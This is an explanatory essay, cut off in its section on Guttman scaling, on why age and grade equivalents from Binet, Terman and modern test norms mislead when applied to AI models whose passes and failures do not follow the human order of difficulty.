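# Age and grade levels as measures of AI: the assumption that passing harder items implies passing easier ones

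## What an age or grade level says about a person or a model

An age or grade level expresses a test result by comparing it with children's results. If someone answers 34 of 60 questions correctly, and a typical seven-year-old also answers about 34, a tester can report "the level of a seven-year-old". Psychologists have reported results this way since Alfred Binet's intelligence scale of the early 1900s, and many schools still do so for reading and arithmetic. Company heads, forecasters and journalists now describe artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms and have extended the scale to university degrees.

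An age or grade level is easy to understand, but it reflects only how many answers were correct, not which ones. The missing information usually matters little for children, but it can matter a good deal for AI models.

### Two respondents with the same score

In an imaginary example, a tester gives six questions to a large group of children aged four to twelve, then gives the same questions to another child and an AI model.

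| Question | Share of the group that fails | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one of two crossing lines to its end | 10% | pass | fail |
| Count the blocks in a picture of a small stack | 20% | pass | fail |
| Find the odd one out among nine similar drawings | 35% | pass | fail |
| Give the meaning of "reluctant" | 60% | fail | pass |
| Divide 952 by 17 | 80% | fail | pass |
| Solve 3x + 7 = 25 | 90% | fail | pass |

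Both respondents score three out of six. If the typical seven-year-old also scores three, both are "at the level of a seven-year-old". Someone who knows only that label will guess that each respondent passed the first three questions. That guess is right on all six questions for the child and wrong on all six for the model.

Real models are seldom this extreme, but milder cases exist. On *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models work out what other people know and feel, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a task that children typically master early and 96% on one they master later, which involves hidden emotions.

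### Definitions

An item is one question or task on a test, which the respondent either passes or fails. The reference population is the group whose results set the order of difficulty and the meaning of a score, which in the table is children aged four to twelve. An item's difficulty is the share of the reference population that fails it, so the equation, which 90% of the children fail, is the hardest of the six.

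The response pattern is the full record of passes and failures. If we order the items from easiest to hardest and write 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the child's pattern is 111000 and the model's is 000111. The total score is the number of passes.

Difficulty in this sense depends on both the item and the group answering it. If the tester gave the same six questions to children who were still learning English, the vocabulary question would probably rank as harder, while the crossing-lines question would stay where it was. A pocket calculator gets the division right every time but cannot attempt the crossing-lines question. An order of difficulty taken from one group may therefore not hold for a respondent outside it.

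The cumulative assumption is that a respondent who passes an item also passes every easier one. Let x(j) be 1 if the respondent passes item j and 0 if not. If item j is easier than item k, then x(k) = 1 implies x(j) = 1.

The assumption rules out most response patterns. Six pass-or-fail items allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 patterns. If the items are ordered from easiest to hardest and 1 marks a pass, only seven patterns satisfy the assumption: 000000, 100000, 110000 and so on up to 111111, one for each possible total. A total of three could otherwise come from any of 20 patterns, but under the assumption it can only come from 111000. On a test of 60 items, the assumption cuts more than a billion billion possible patterns to 61.

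The assumption lets a reader infer from a total score which items were answered correctly. It also implies that anyone who fails an easy item will fail the harder ones. A reader told that someone is at a seven-year-old's level therefore expects that person to be able to do what younger children can do, but not much that only older children can do. Both expectations are wrong for the model in the table, which does worse on the easy items and better on the hard ones than the label suggests.

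No group of children fits the assumption perfectly, because children guess, make careless mistakes and lose interest. The practical question is how closely a group fits it.

### Three claims behind one label

A speaker who places a respondent "at the level of a seven-year-old" may mean any of the following:

- the respondent's total equals that of the typical seven-year-old (the score claim);
- the respondent can do what seven-year-olds can do (the ability claim);
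- the respondent will develop or behave as seven-year-olds do (the development claim).

The score claim requires only a count of correct answers and a table of children's results, and it is true of both respondents above.

Only the ability claim needs the cumulative assumption, that a respondent who passes harder items would also pass easier ones. Without it, we can't tell from a total of three whether the respondent can count blocks, because even on a fair sample of items, a respondent might pass harder ones and fail easier ones. The claim also needs the items to be a fair sample of what seven-year-olds do, since a parent can learn little from a reading test about whether a child can tie a shoelace.

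The development claim needs a different kind of evidence, because the cumulative assumption concerns only the order of items at one sitting. It does not cover how the respondent acquired an ability or what the respondent will be able to do next year. Even two people with the same total can differ in both respects. An adult with an intellectual disability may earn the same total as a typical seven-year-old, but the adult has decades more experience, and nobody should expect the adult to earn an eight-year-old's total a year later.

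In ordinary talk, people don't keep these claims separate. A speaker has evidence only for the score claim, but the hearer comes to believe the ability claim too, and often some of the development claim. The same happens with degree labels, except that the reference population is people who hold the degree instead of children.

### School levels and degrees given to AI

Most AI systems given these labels are language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Companies train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions. A multimodal model takes in images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to compare models.

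People suspected that machines might not follow the human order before any of these systems existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers than acquire a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

Some labels are based on impressions. In the best-known example, from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner matched three OpenAI language models to stages of school. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called the comparison "highly imperfect" and GPT-4 "somewhat uneven". Exam results also supported the GPT-4 label, since the model outscored most high schoolers on the SAT and on Advanced Placement exams.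 The standard for the two earlier models was looser, since what impressed people about each model only had to be something that would have been impressive from a child of that age.

That standard reflects a model's best work. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-2 could barely count to five but could produce a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, in a heavily cherry-picked sample. Few preschoolers could write that story and many can count to five, so even at the lowest level of the scale, the model did better on the harder task than on the easier one.

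Describing models by successive grade levels encourages people to expect the next level, as they would with a growing child. Aschenbrenner expected another jump of the same size by 2027, though he based this on trends in computing power and algorithms, and on removing obvious handicaps such as a lack of tools. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed the high-schooler comparison as the first of the essay's leaps of faith, because the rest of the argument used it as a baseline.

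When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared talking to GPT-3 with talking to a high school student, GPT-4 with a college student, and GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and Altman also placed GPT-4 one stage higher than Aschenbrenner did. Both men were describing their impressions of the models, since two testers comparing the same answers with the same table of children's results could not disagree in this way.

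Other labels are based on a total test score. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the hardest subset of the questions, and o1 outscored them. OpenAI added that the result did not imply that o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it was better at some problems that a PhD holder should be able to solve.

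With one attempt at each question, o1 got 77.3% right overall, but 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Human experts are uneven across subjects too, so these differences don't prove that o1's response pattern is strange. They do mean that "PhD-level" described the model better in some subjects than in others.

Within a year, the spoken version of the claim no longer included the limit. PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* quotes Altman promising "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" at the GPT-5 launch. The written announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), used the vaguer phrase "expert-level intelligence". A month earlier, the BBC reported, Elon Musk had called the rival chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything". These claims set no limit on what the models can do, which encourages people to assume that the models can also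 do easier tasks, just as an employer who hires a physicist assumes the physicist can count.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected to that inference in September 2025. In remarks quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he said today's systems are "not PhD intelligences". They had some PhD-level abilities, he said, but could still make simple mistakes in high school maths and counting if a question was put in a certain way. Futurism contrasted his remarks with Altman's. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI and gave no figures for how often such mistakes occur, so his remarks show only that a leading developer rejected the ability claim. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that he made the point again in February 2026, contrasting gold-medal results in international mathematics competitions with simple errors on reworded questions.

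Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested leading multimodal models on *BabyVision*, a benchmark of picture puzzles, and most scored well below the average three-year-old. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* brought the comparison to a wider public. These scores don't show that the models see the way a toddler sees. Chen and colleagues point out that the same kind of model does well at recognising people and places and at answering questions on medical images, which no toddler can answer. They call this an "inverted profile of competence". A model with an inverted profile systematically passes items that are hard for the reference population and fails items that are easy for it. It can therefore earn a PhD label and a toddler label in the same month, which would be impossible on a single cumulative scale.

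Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly tested the development claim in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*. They built ten browser-based tasks modeled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test, and scored AI agents (models that act, here by clicking and typing) against age norms for 6 to 16 to see whether they would behave like a child of a given age on request. When told to act a certain age, most models still gave the best answers they could, and their scores rose only weakly or irregularly with the age requested. Detailed instructions about how children of each age speak, remember and reason helped the stronger commercial models match the requested age. Language was fairly easy to adjust, but memory and visual reasoning remained hard to match to an age.

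The procedure also shows how easily a test can build in the cumulative assumption. Each agent starts at an item chosen for the target age and goes back to easier ones only if it fails the first two. This saves time with children, but an agent that passes both opening items is never tested on the easier ones, so its score contains no evidence about them.

Models can also move up the scale much faster than a typical child, whose age level rises by about a year each year. When The Decoder wrote about BabyVision, AI systems were scoring zero on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that test basic ideas such as cause and effect and that people solve in minutes. In September of the same year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on that benchmark for the company's new model. A level given to "AI" in January may therefore not describe any model on sale by the autumn.

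When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as an "alien mind" (Martindale, 2026, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*). Unlike a school level, this label does not imply that the model can do whatever a younger child can, but it also does not help prospective users work out which items the model will pass.

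## How Binet's scale turns passed items into a mental age

Age levels for intelligence began with a problem in French schools. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission ruled that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but it did not decide what the examiner should ask. Doctors had no common standard. One asylum physician described a child who arrived with four certificates, each giving a different diagnosis.

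The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon tried to supply the missing method. Binet's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) gives the purpose as finding out whether a child "is normal or retarded". The first series, from the same year, had 30 tests in rough order of difficulty, with no ages attached. The 1908 version sorted the tests by age, and a revision followed in 1911. All three versions appear in English in Binet and Simon's *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), translated by Elizabeth Kite. A "test" in these texts is a single short task, or one item.

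### Placing a test at an age

Binet and Simon tried each task on children of different ages and assigned it to an age at which most children passed. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who revised the scale for American use, reported that the usual threshold was two thirds to three quarters of the children of that age. He wrote in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916) that Binet chose this threshold because it gave the average child a mental age equal to their actual age. Binet also discarded tasks whose pass rate hardly rose with age, which favoured a regular order among the tasks he kept.

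On the 1911 scale, naming a key, a knife and a penny is a test for age four, and naming four colours is a test for age seven. The colour test was set at age eight in 1908, but 38 of 42 eight-year-olds passed it, so the revision moved it down a year. Using the words "Paris", "fortune" and "stream" in one sentence is a test for age twelve. Scarcely a third of ten-year-olds could do it, while all twelve-year-olds could, according to Binet and Simon's *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (1915), first published in French in 1911.

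The scale used one set of pictures to test children at three ages. Three-year-olds list the people and objects they see, seven-year-olds describe what is going on, and by fifteen a child should be able to interpret the scene. Binet and Simon wrote in 1908 that they would not have guessed that children take from age four to age seven to get from repeating three digits to repeating five.

The reference population was small and local. In 1908 Binet and Simon examined 203 children in Paris schools and found 103 at the level of their own age, 44 above it and 56 below. Only 14 were as much as two years above or below, but Binet later explained that they had picked children making regular progress at school. When the head of a school in the richest quarter of Paris tested seven or eight pupils, some scored four or even five years ahead of their age. Terman reported that later research had found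 many of the tests assigned to the wrong age by one year, and several by two. A "seven-year level" on this scale therefore meant roughly the level of a seven-year-old in an ordinary Paris school.

### The scoring rules of 1908 and 1911

After an examination, the examiner has a column of plus and minus signs. The signs rarely change from plus to minus at a single point, so the examiner needs a rule for turning the column into an age. Binet and Simon admitted that their choice was partly arbitrary, and that with another rule "one would arrive at quite different results".

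The 1908 rule has two steps:

- The child's level is the highest age at which the child passes all the tests, with one failure allowed at that age.
- The child gains one year for at least five passes above that level, or two years for at least ten.

Ernest missed one test at nine and one at ten, so his level was ten. Jean, aged nine, missed too many tests at both ages and started from a level of eight. But he passed three tests at nine and three at ten, and these six passes added a year, bringing him to nine.

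The 1908 scale had eight tests at age seven but only four at age four, so a pass was not worth the same amount at every age. The 1911 revision had five tests at almost every age, which allowed a simpler rule. The examiner starts from the age at which the child passes all the tests and adds a fifth of a year for every pass beyond it. In Binet's example, an eight-year-old passes everything at six, two tests at seven, three at eight, two at nine and one at ten. The eight extra passes add 1.6 years, so the child's level is 7.6. Binet warned against trusting the fraction too much because it changed noticeably from one examination to the next.

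The Binet and Simon manual of the same year uses only whole years. Five extra passes add one year, ten add two and fifteen add three, so the same eight-year-old would get a mental age of 7 instead of 7.6.

The rules can also give levels a full year apart for the same answers. Suppose a child passes every test up to age six, four of the five tests at seven and none of the harder ones. The 1908 rule allows the one failure and gives a level of seven. The rule that counts fifths gives 6.8, and the manual's rule gives six.

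### Terman's months and Stern's quotient

Terman's 1916 scale uses smaller units. It has six tests for each age from three to ten, and each test passed adds two months to a person's mental age, the age at which children typically perform as that person did. Harder tests add more because their age levels are further apart: three months each at age twelve, four at fourteen, five for average adults and six for superior adults. Terman called these values "in a sense arbitrary" but defended them because they placed ordinary adults at the average adult level.

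In one of Terman's worked examples, a child passes all six tests for age six, five for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten. These 17 passes are worth 34 months. Terman then adds five years for the ages below six, under the heading "credit presupposed", and reaches a mental age of seven years and ten months.

The German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age, a ratio that became the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A child exactly at the norm gets a quotient of 1 at any age, as Kovacs and Pléh explain in *William Stern* (2023).

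### Credit for tests the child never took

The five presupposed years in Terman's example make up well over half of the child's mental age, but the examiner gave no tests from those years. Terman's rule counts those easier tests as passed, on the cumulative assumption that a child who passes all six tests for age six would pass them too.

Assuming that a child who passes harder tests would also pass easier ones saves a lot of work. Binet's full 1911 scale has 54 tests, and young children tire. Binet and Simon also found that hard questions at the start discouraged a child, while very easy ones made the child suspect a joke and stop trying. They therefore began with the tests for the child's own age. Terman usually began one age lower. If the child failed any test there, the examiner went back, age by age, to a group in which the child passed everything, then worked upward to a group in which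 the child failed everything.

Later versions of Terman's test, the Stanford-Binet, call these two limits the basal age and the ceiling age. *The Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scale*, a short teaching page, defines the basal age as the level at which the person passes all the tests and the ceiling age as the level at which the person fails them all. The examiner starts slightly below the expected mental age, moves up or down to find both levels, and counts everything below the basal age as passed and everything above the ceiling age as failed. According to *The importance of low IQ to early diagnosis of autism*, the Mullen Scales, a test for young children, also order their items by difficulty, in nine age steps modeled on Binet's and Terman's.

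For most children the unseen answers are a safe guess, but the resulting mental age is no evidence for them.

Binet relied on the same assumption when he set his norms. In the trials for the 1911 revision, examiners gave eight-year-olds the tests for ages eight, nine and ten, and went back to easier ones only when a child did badly. As a result, only ten of a group of 42 were asked to repeat five digits, and five of them succeeded. Binet thought a pass rate of one half would be misleading, because the other 32 had done well enough on other tests that they seemed certain to pass. He therefore counted five failures out of 42, for a pass rate of 88%. Similarly, he counted children as failing the hard tests they had never reached.

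Binet's reasoning was sensible, because the ten children were the weaker ones. He admitted that the method was somewhat arbitrary, but he thought it far more dangerous to leave the raw figures uninterpreted. Even so, he used the adjusted figures to justify the order of his tests, so the order of difficulty depends partly on the cumulative assumption.

### Uneven results in children

Neither Binet nor Terman believed that children followed the order exactly. Binet and Simon wrote that they could not find an order in which a child would pass every test up to some point and fail every test after it. An examiner could arrange such an order for one child, but it would not fit the next. Ten nine-year-olds passed 44 of 50 attempts at the nine-year tests and 36 of 50 at the ten-year tests, and different children failed different tests.

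Psychologists call this spread of passes and failures scatter. One of Binet and Simon's cases was René, a seven-year-old who could make change for a coin and put weights in order, both nine-year tests in 1908. But he read the eight-year passage with difficulty, remembered nothing of it, and failed the eight-year dictation. The examiners blamed a lack of schooling for most of his failures and placed him a year ahead of his age.

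They suggested two general causes of scatter. Memory, manual skill and other abilities develop at different speeds in different children, and a child's attention can lapse during any test. They therefore thought it absurd to judge a child's intelligence by one test.

Terman also found that a child's passes and failures overlapped across three or four years of the scale, with a failure or two at one age, a few more at the next, and so on until there were no passes left. He attributed this to uneven abilities and to differences in what children had happened to learn. Rarely, a child failed several tests at one age and passed most of those for the next. Terman did not think such cases counted against the scale, because a mental age "strikes a kind of average" and he wanted to know the average.

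In 1908 Binet and Simon had looked for reversals of that sort in the answers of 70 children. They found no child who missed the level of one age but reached that of a higher one. This is evidence of a rough order, but it is weaker than it sounds. They compared whole age levels and forgave one failure at each, so a child could fail an easier test and pass a harder one without being counted as a reversal. They also could not know whether a child would have failed easy tests that the child never took.

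They met a few children whom the rules did not fit. One six-year-old girl failed two of the tests for age four, four for age five and five for age six. She had a very weak memory and could not repeat sentences or digits correctly, and the examiners heard that she had had epileptic attacks. They wrote that such exceptions usually turned up in "abnormal cases". Terman likewise found that children with intellectual disabilities had more scatter than others, and he insisted that examiners test them thoroughly rather than rely on the shortcut.

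Binet and Simon also wanted examiners to consider more than the plus and minus signs. They wrote that their method was not like the weighing machine in a railway station that prints a person's weight on a ticket. They recommended an exclamation mark for absurd failures, such as when a child who can count to 30 miscounts 13 coins by ten. These marks do not affect the mental age. Stern later made a related complaint about his own quotient. According to Kovacs and Pléh, he thought that two people with the same IQ usually have very different profiles, and that the number is at best a "first crude approximation".

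### One record, three mental ages

The choice of scoring rule matters little when scatter is narrow, but it can decide the result when a respondent passes harder tests but fails easier ones. In a simplified example, a child and an AI model take all 40 tests on a scale with five tests for each age from three to ten. Both start with two years of credit, because the scale has no tests for the first two years, and each pass adds a fifth of a year.

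| Age of the tests | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's passes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Model's passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The child has ordinary scatter at seven and eight. The model has an inverted profile, with more failures the easier the tests become. Three plausible scoring rules give these mental ages:

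| Scoring rule | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Count every pass and add the two-year floor | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Find the age up to which the respondent passes everything, then add a fifth for each later pass | 7.0 | below 3 |
| Take the highest age at which the respondent passes everything | 6 | 10 |

Counting passed tests gives both respondents a mental age of 2 + 25/5 = 7.0. The basal rule also gives the child 7.0, from a basal of six and five later passes. The model fails all five tests at age three, so it has no basal, and an examiner who follows the rule strictly has to place it below the bottom of the scale.

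The last rule is essentially the first step of the 1908 rule. It gives the child a mental age of six, which the 1908 bonus for five further passes would raise to seven. The model gets ten, which is a minimum because the scale has no harder tests. Binet and Simon noted in 1908 that a pupil who passed every thirteen-year test might likewise be further ahead by an unknown amount.

The child's three results lie within a year of each other, while the model's range from below three to ten. The model passes as many items as a typical seven-year-old, fails at the three-year level, and passes every item at the ten-year level. Someone who hears only one of these ages can't work out the other two.

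These results assume that the examiner gives all 40 tests. In practice, an examiner would probably start in the middle and use the shortcuts. Under Terman's minimum standard for normal children, the examiner can stop going back at an age with only one failure and stop going up at an age with only one pass.

Suppose the examiner starts at age seven. The model passes four of the five tests, and a single failure gives the examiner no reason to go back to easier ones. The model then passes all 15 tests at eight, nine and ten, so the examiner has seen 19 passes in 20 tests. The mental age is 9.8, the sum of six years of presupposed credit, 0.8 for the passes at seven and 3.0 for the rest. The model gets the six years in full, although it would have failed 14 of the 20 easier tests that it never took.

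If the examiner starts at age eight, the model scores 10.0 with no recorded failures. If the examiner starts at six, the model fails two tests, so the examiner goes back through ages five, four and three. This reveals every gap and lowers the total to 7.0. The child scores 7.0 from all three starting points.

Terman's stricter procedure, in which the examiner goes back after any failure, would catch the gaps if testing started at seven but not if it started at eight. Terman gave his strongest warnings about thoroughness for children whose results he expected to be uneven, and an examiner who sees 19 passes in 20 tests has little reason to expect uneven results. The procedure that Shen, Zhang and colleagues used with AI agents can miss gaps in a similar way.

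An examiner can choose a child's starting level from the child's age. A model has no comparable age, so the examiner has to guess. In this example, guessing seven instead of six adds 2.8 years to the result.

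## How total scores become age and grade equivalents

Binet assigned each item to an age, but modern publishers usually work from total scores. They give the same test to samples of children at several ages or grades, make a table of the typical total in each group, and look up later respondents' totals in it. The test publisher HMH defines an age equivalent as the age at which a given score is the median, or middle, score. A grade equivalent works the same way with school grades.

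### From medians to a grade

Suppose a publisher writes a 40-item arithmetic test for fourth-graders and gives it to children starting third, fourth and fifth grade. The median totals are 20, 26 and 30. A child who scores 26 therefore gets a grade equivalent of 4.0.

No group has a median of 28, so the publisher interpolates, assuming that the typical total rises in a straight line from one grade to the next. A total of 28 is halfway between 26 and 30:

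4 + (28 − 26) / (30 − 26) = 4.5

Publishers treat the digit after the decimal point in a grade equivalent as a month in a ten-month school year. The publisher of the Iowa Assessments, a series of US school tests, tests each grade in spring, so the median fourth-grader gets 4.8 and the median fifth-grader gets 5.8. Riverside Insights' *Web Reporting Score Interpretation Guide* (2013) says that average growth is ten months a year "by definition".

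Totals above 30 require extrapolation, because no group in the sample had a higher median. The typical total's yearly gain has fallen from six items to four. If it stays at four, a score of 34 gives a grade equivalent of 6.0. If each year's gain is instead two thirds of the one before, 34 gives about 6.8.

The gap widens near the top of the test. Suppose an AI model answers 39 of the 40 items correctly. On the straight line, that score corresponds to grade 7.25. On the slowing curve, the typical total approaches 38 but never reaches it, so no grade corresponds to 39. Both results come from the same answers, and no seventh-grader has taken the test, so neither curve has been checked at that grade.

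Real tables also contain extrapolated values. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes publishers giving a fourth-grade test to third- and fifth-graders as well, then fitting a trend line. On the Iowa tests, scores above grade 12 are extrapolations, and the scale stops at "13+". The publisher also assumed uniform growth before kindergarten to produce scores such as P.3, where P stands for pre-kindergarten, although no children that young took the tests.

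A publisher can avoid some of this guesswork by giving every grade one special test that covers the material of all the grades. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) describes this design, which the older Iowa Tests of Basic Skills used. Its drawback is that many children face questions unsuitable for their grade.

### Where the cumulative assumption comes in

The calculation uses only totals, so someone who passes the 28 hardest items gets the same 4.5 as someone who passes the 28 easiest.

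The children in the sample don't need to fit a cumulative order either. If each child could answer a random selection of the items, and older children could answer more of them, the medians could still be 20, 26 and 30, and the publisher would print the same table. A table of grade equivalents is therefore no evidence that the items form a cumulative order.

People add the assumption that passing harder items implies passing easier ones when they read an age or grade equivalent as a list of skills. Maryland Public Schools' *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* distinguishes general claims, such as "can read at the second grade level", from specific ones, such as "can decode initial consonants". A total score supports a specific claim only if we know what people with that score can usually do.

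Test developers make this step with a formal method called scale anchoring. They first find the score at which a chosen share of students answers each item correctly. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American survey of school achievement, has used 74% for multiple-choice items. Subject experts then study the items near a given score and describe the skills of students who reach it. Tong and Kolen explain that the method assumes students can do everything described at or below their level.

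That is the cumulative assumption applied to skills. It holds only approximately, even for the students who supplied the data. At a threshold of 74%, about a quarter of students at the relevant score would miss the item. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that Binet and Simon's scale can be seen as an anchored scale of this kind, and cites critics who found the descriptions too subjective or poorly supported by statistics.

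For a model, even the 74% may not hold, because it comes from students' answers.

### A fourth-grader who scores 7.5

A grade equivalent of 7.5 on a fourth-grade mathematics test means that a fourth-grader got as many items right as a typical student in the middle of seventh grade would be expected to get on the same test. It doesn't show that the child is ready for seventh-grade mathematics, though the child's parents may well think so. If the test has no questions on negative numbers, for example, no one can tell from the score whether the child understands them.

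GP Schools' *Understanding Grade Equivalents and Other Standardized Test Scores*, a guide for parents, describes a grade equivalent as a comparison on "grade-level material". If a fourth-grader scores 6.2 in reading, Riverside Insights advises against moving her to sixth grade. The score mainly indicates that she did exceptionally well on the fourth-grade test.

The parents may also assume that their child has mastered everything taught in the first three grades. That is a safer guess, because the child has probably been through those grades and teachers have had a chance to notice any large gaps. But it relies on what people know about schooling rather than on the test score, since a fourth-grade test may contain few first-grade questions.

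That knowledge doesn't help with a model. A model that scores 7.5 might still be unable to read a clock or measure a line with a ruler, and no teacher has had a year of classes in which to notice.

### Thurstone's objection

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the American psychologist Thurstone called mental age a failure, partly because testers used the term for two different quantities. A score's mental age could be the age at which that score is average, or the average age of the people who earn it.

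The age at which a given score is average usually differs from the average age of people who get that score. Thurstone illustrated the difference with the table of heights and weights on a drugstore scale, which gives the average weight for each height. Someone who knows only their weight can't read the table backwards to find the average height of people who weigh the same, because that would take a different table.

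A small example with nine children shows why:

| Age | Scores of the three children | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 30, 40, 50 | 40 |

Ten-year-olds score 40 on average, so a score of 40 corresponds to a mental age of ten in the usual sense. But the two children who scored 40 are eight and ten, so their average age is nine. Similarly, six-year-olds score 20 on average, but the children who scored 20 have an average age of seven.

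These are two regression lines, one predicting score from age and the other age from score. Let r be the correlation between age and score. If a score's mental age in the usual sense is d years from the sample's average age, the people who earn that score have an average age only r² × d years from the sample's average. In the example, r² is 0.5 and the sample's average age is eight, so people whose score gives a mental age of ten are nine years old on average.

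The two figures agree at every score only if age and score are perfectly correlated, which Thurstone considered impossible. Without a perfect correlation, they still agree at the centre of the sample, which here is a score of 30.

The average age at a score also depends on who takes the test. If three twelve-year-olds join the sample and score 40, 50 and 60, the average age of the children who scored 40 rises from nine to ten, while the average score of ten-year-olds stays at 40. Publishers generally use the typical score at each age, which doesn't change when children of other ages join the sample.

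Thurstone's main objection was that both definitions fail for adults. Average scores stop rising somewhere in the teens, so if 16-year-olds and 40-year-olds have the same average, a mental age of 16 is also a mental age of 40. Testers could choose the lowest matching age, but then no age would correspond to a score above the adult average. Averaging the ages of people with a typical adult score doesn't work either, because the result depends on how many people of each age the tester includes.

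He proposed comparing children with others their own age. An eight-year-old might be at the 70th percentile among eight-year-olds and at the 50th among ten-year-olds. That child is as bright as the average ten-year-old, but does not have a "mental age" of ten.

A model has no age group, so a tester can't compare its score with those of its own age group. The tester can still report that the model outscored 70% of a sample of eight-year-olds. But if a model outscores the average adult, it has no mental age in the usual sense, and estimating its actual age from its score is pointless.

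### Unequal years and overlapping grades

The number of items that a year represents varies along these scales. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives an example from the PPVT-III, a vocabulary test. Raising a score from 50 to 55 adds four months to the age equivalent, while raising it from 165 to 170 adds 22 months. Children learn more slowly as they get older, so a few extra items correspond to a much longer period of growth.

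The Iowa tests also have a standard-score scale, on which the median rises by 18 points from first to second grade but by only five from eleventh to twelfth. The grade equivalent rises by ten months in both cases. The slowdown in standard scores is partly a choice. Tong and Kolen report that the developers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills assigned a value to each grade's median based on how they expected growth to proceed. But other scaling methods also tend to show growth slowing.

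*Grade equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* finds that students' grade equivalents spread out markedly when growth slows, even if the underlying differences between students stay the same. It compares this with measuring height in age equivalents. Two extra centimetres equal a few months of growth for a young child but could equal years of growth for a teenager who has almost stopped growing.

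When a developer announces that a new model has gained "two years", the number of extra correct answers this represents depends on the old model's score. On the PPVT-III, five more correct answers could raise the age equivalent by nearly two years near the top of the scale, but by only four months near the bottom.

The grades also overlap widely. The American Educational Research Association's *Position Statement on High-Stakes Testing* notes that "grade level" traditionally means a range of scores around the national average. Riverside Insights uses the range of the middle half of students, which in reading runs from a grade equivalent of 3.5 to 6.5 for fourth-graders and from 6.2 to 12.2 for eighth-graders. A grade equivalent of 6.3 would be "on grade level" in every grade from fourth to eighth, so it would not place a student or a model in a single grade.

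Tables also go out of date. Salvia, Ysseldyke and Lee (1975) found in *1972 Revision of the Stanford‐Binet* that, under the revised norms, children's average mental age no longer matched their actual age. The same answers can therefore give a model a different age equivalent depending on which year's children it is compared with.

### Advice from publishers and professional bodies

Pearson warns against using age or grade equivalents to diagnose children or decide where to place them, and says they "cannot be added, subtracted, or averaged". Riverside Insights, however, recommends grade equivalents for measuring a student's growth from year to year, which involves subtracting one from another. It advises against using them to compare a student's strengths across subjects, and concedes that standard scores reflect real growth better. *What is a Grade Equivalent Score?* (2017), from Central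 Rivers AEA, an agency that supports Iowa schools, says grade equivalents measure neither growth nor current standing very well.

The main American guidance on testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by AERA, APA and NCME, which represent education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. Standard 5.5, reproduced in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, requires a clear rationale when developers design scores for criterion-referenced interpretation, that is, as statements of what someone can do. An earlier edition, reproduced in *A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal and societal burden*, also told developers to caution users when a common or likely interpretation lacked evidence. Companies that announce a model's "grade level" are not usually publishing a test, but their readers would benefit from the same warning.

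The best argument for keeping grade equivalents is that people understand them. Riverside Insights says standard scores are much harder to interpret, and prefers grade equivalents when teachers want to estimate a student's yearly growth or current level. A parent needs a table to make sense of a standard score of 200, but can roughly interpret a grade equivalent of 4.8 from knowing what fourth-graders can do.

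Riverside Insights makes this recommendation mainly for elementary schools, where most students follow a similar curriculum. In high school, students take different courses, so their grade level no longer shows what they have studied. A grade level doesn't show what a model has studied either, since the model never followed an elementary curriculum.

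## How to test whether items form a cumulative order

Testing whether items form a cumulative order requires each respondent's result on every item, not just the total scores used to make a table of age or grade equivalents. The usual tests go back to the sociologist Louis Guttman, who worked on surveys of American soldiers in the 1940s.

### Sorting the answers into a triangle

Guttman wrote in a 1944 article, excerpted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), that his routines "require no knowledge of statistics". In the version now in use, the researcher draws a chart with a row for each respondent, ordered by total score, and a column for each item, ordered by difficulty. If the items are cumulative, the passes form a triangle without gaps. Guttman's own charts had a separate column for every possible answer, so the pattern was a parallelogram instead.

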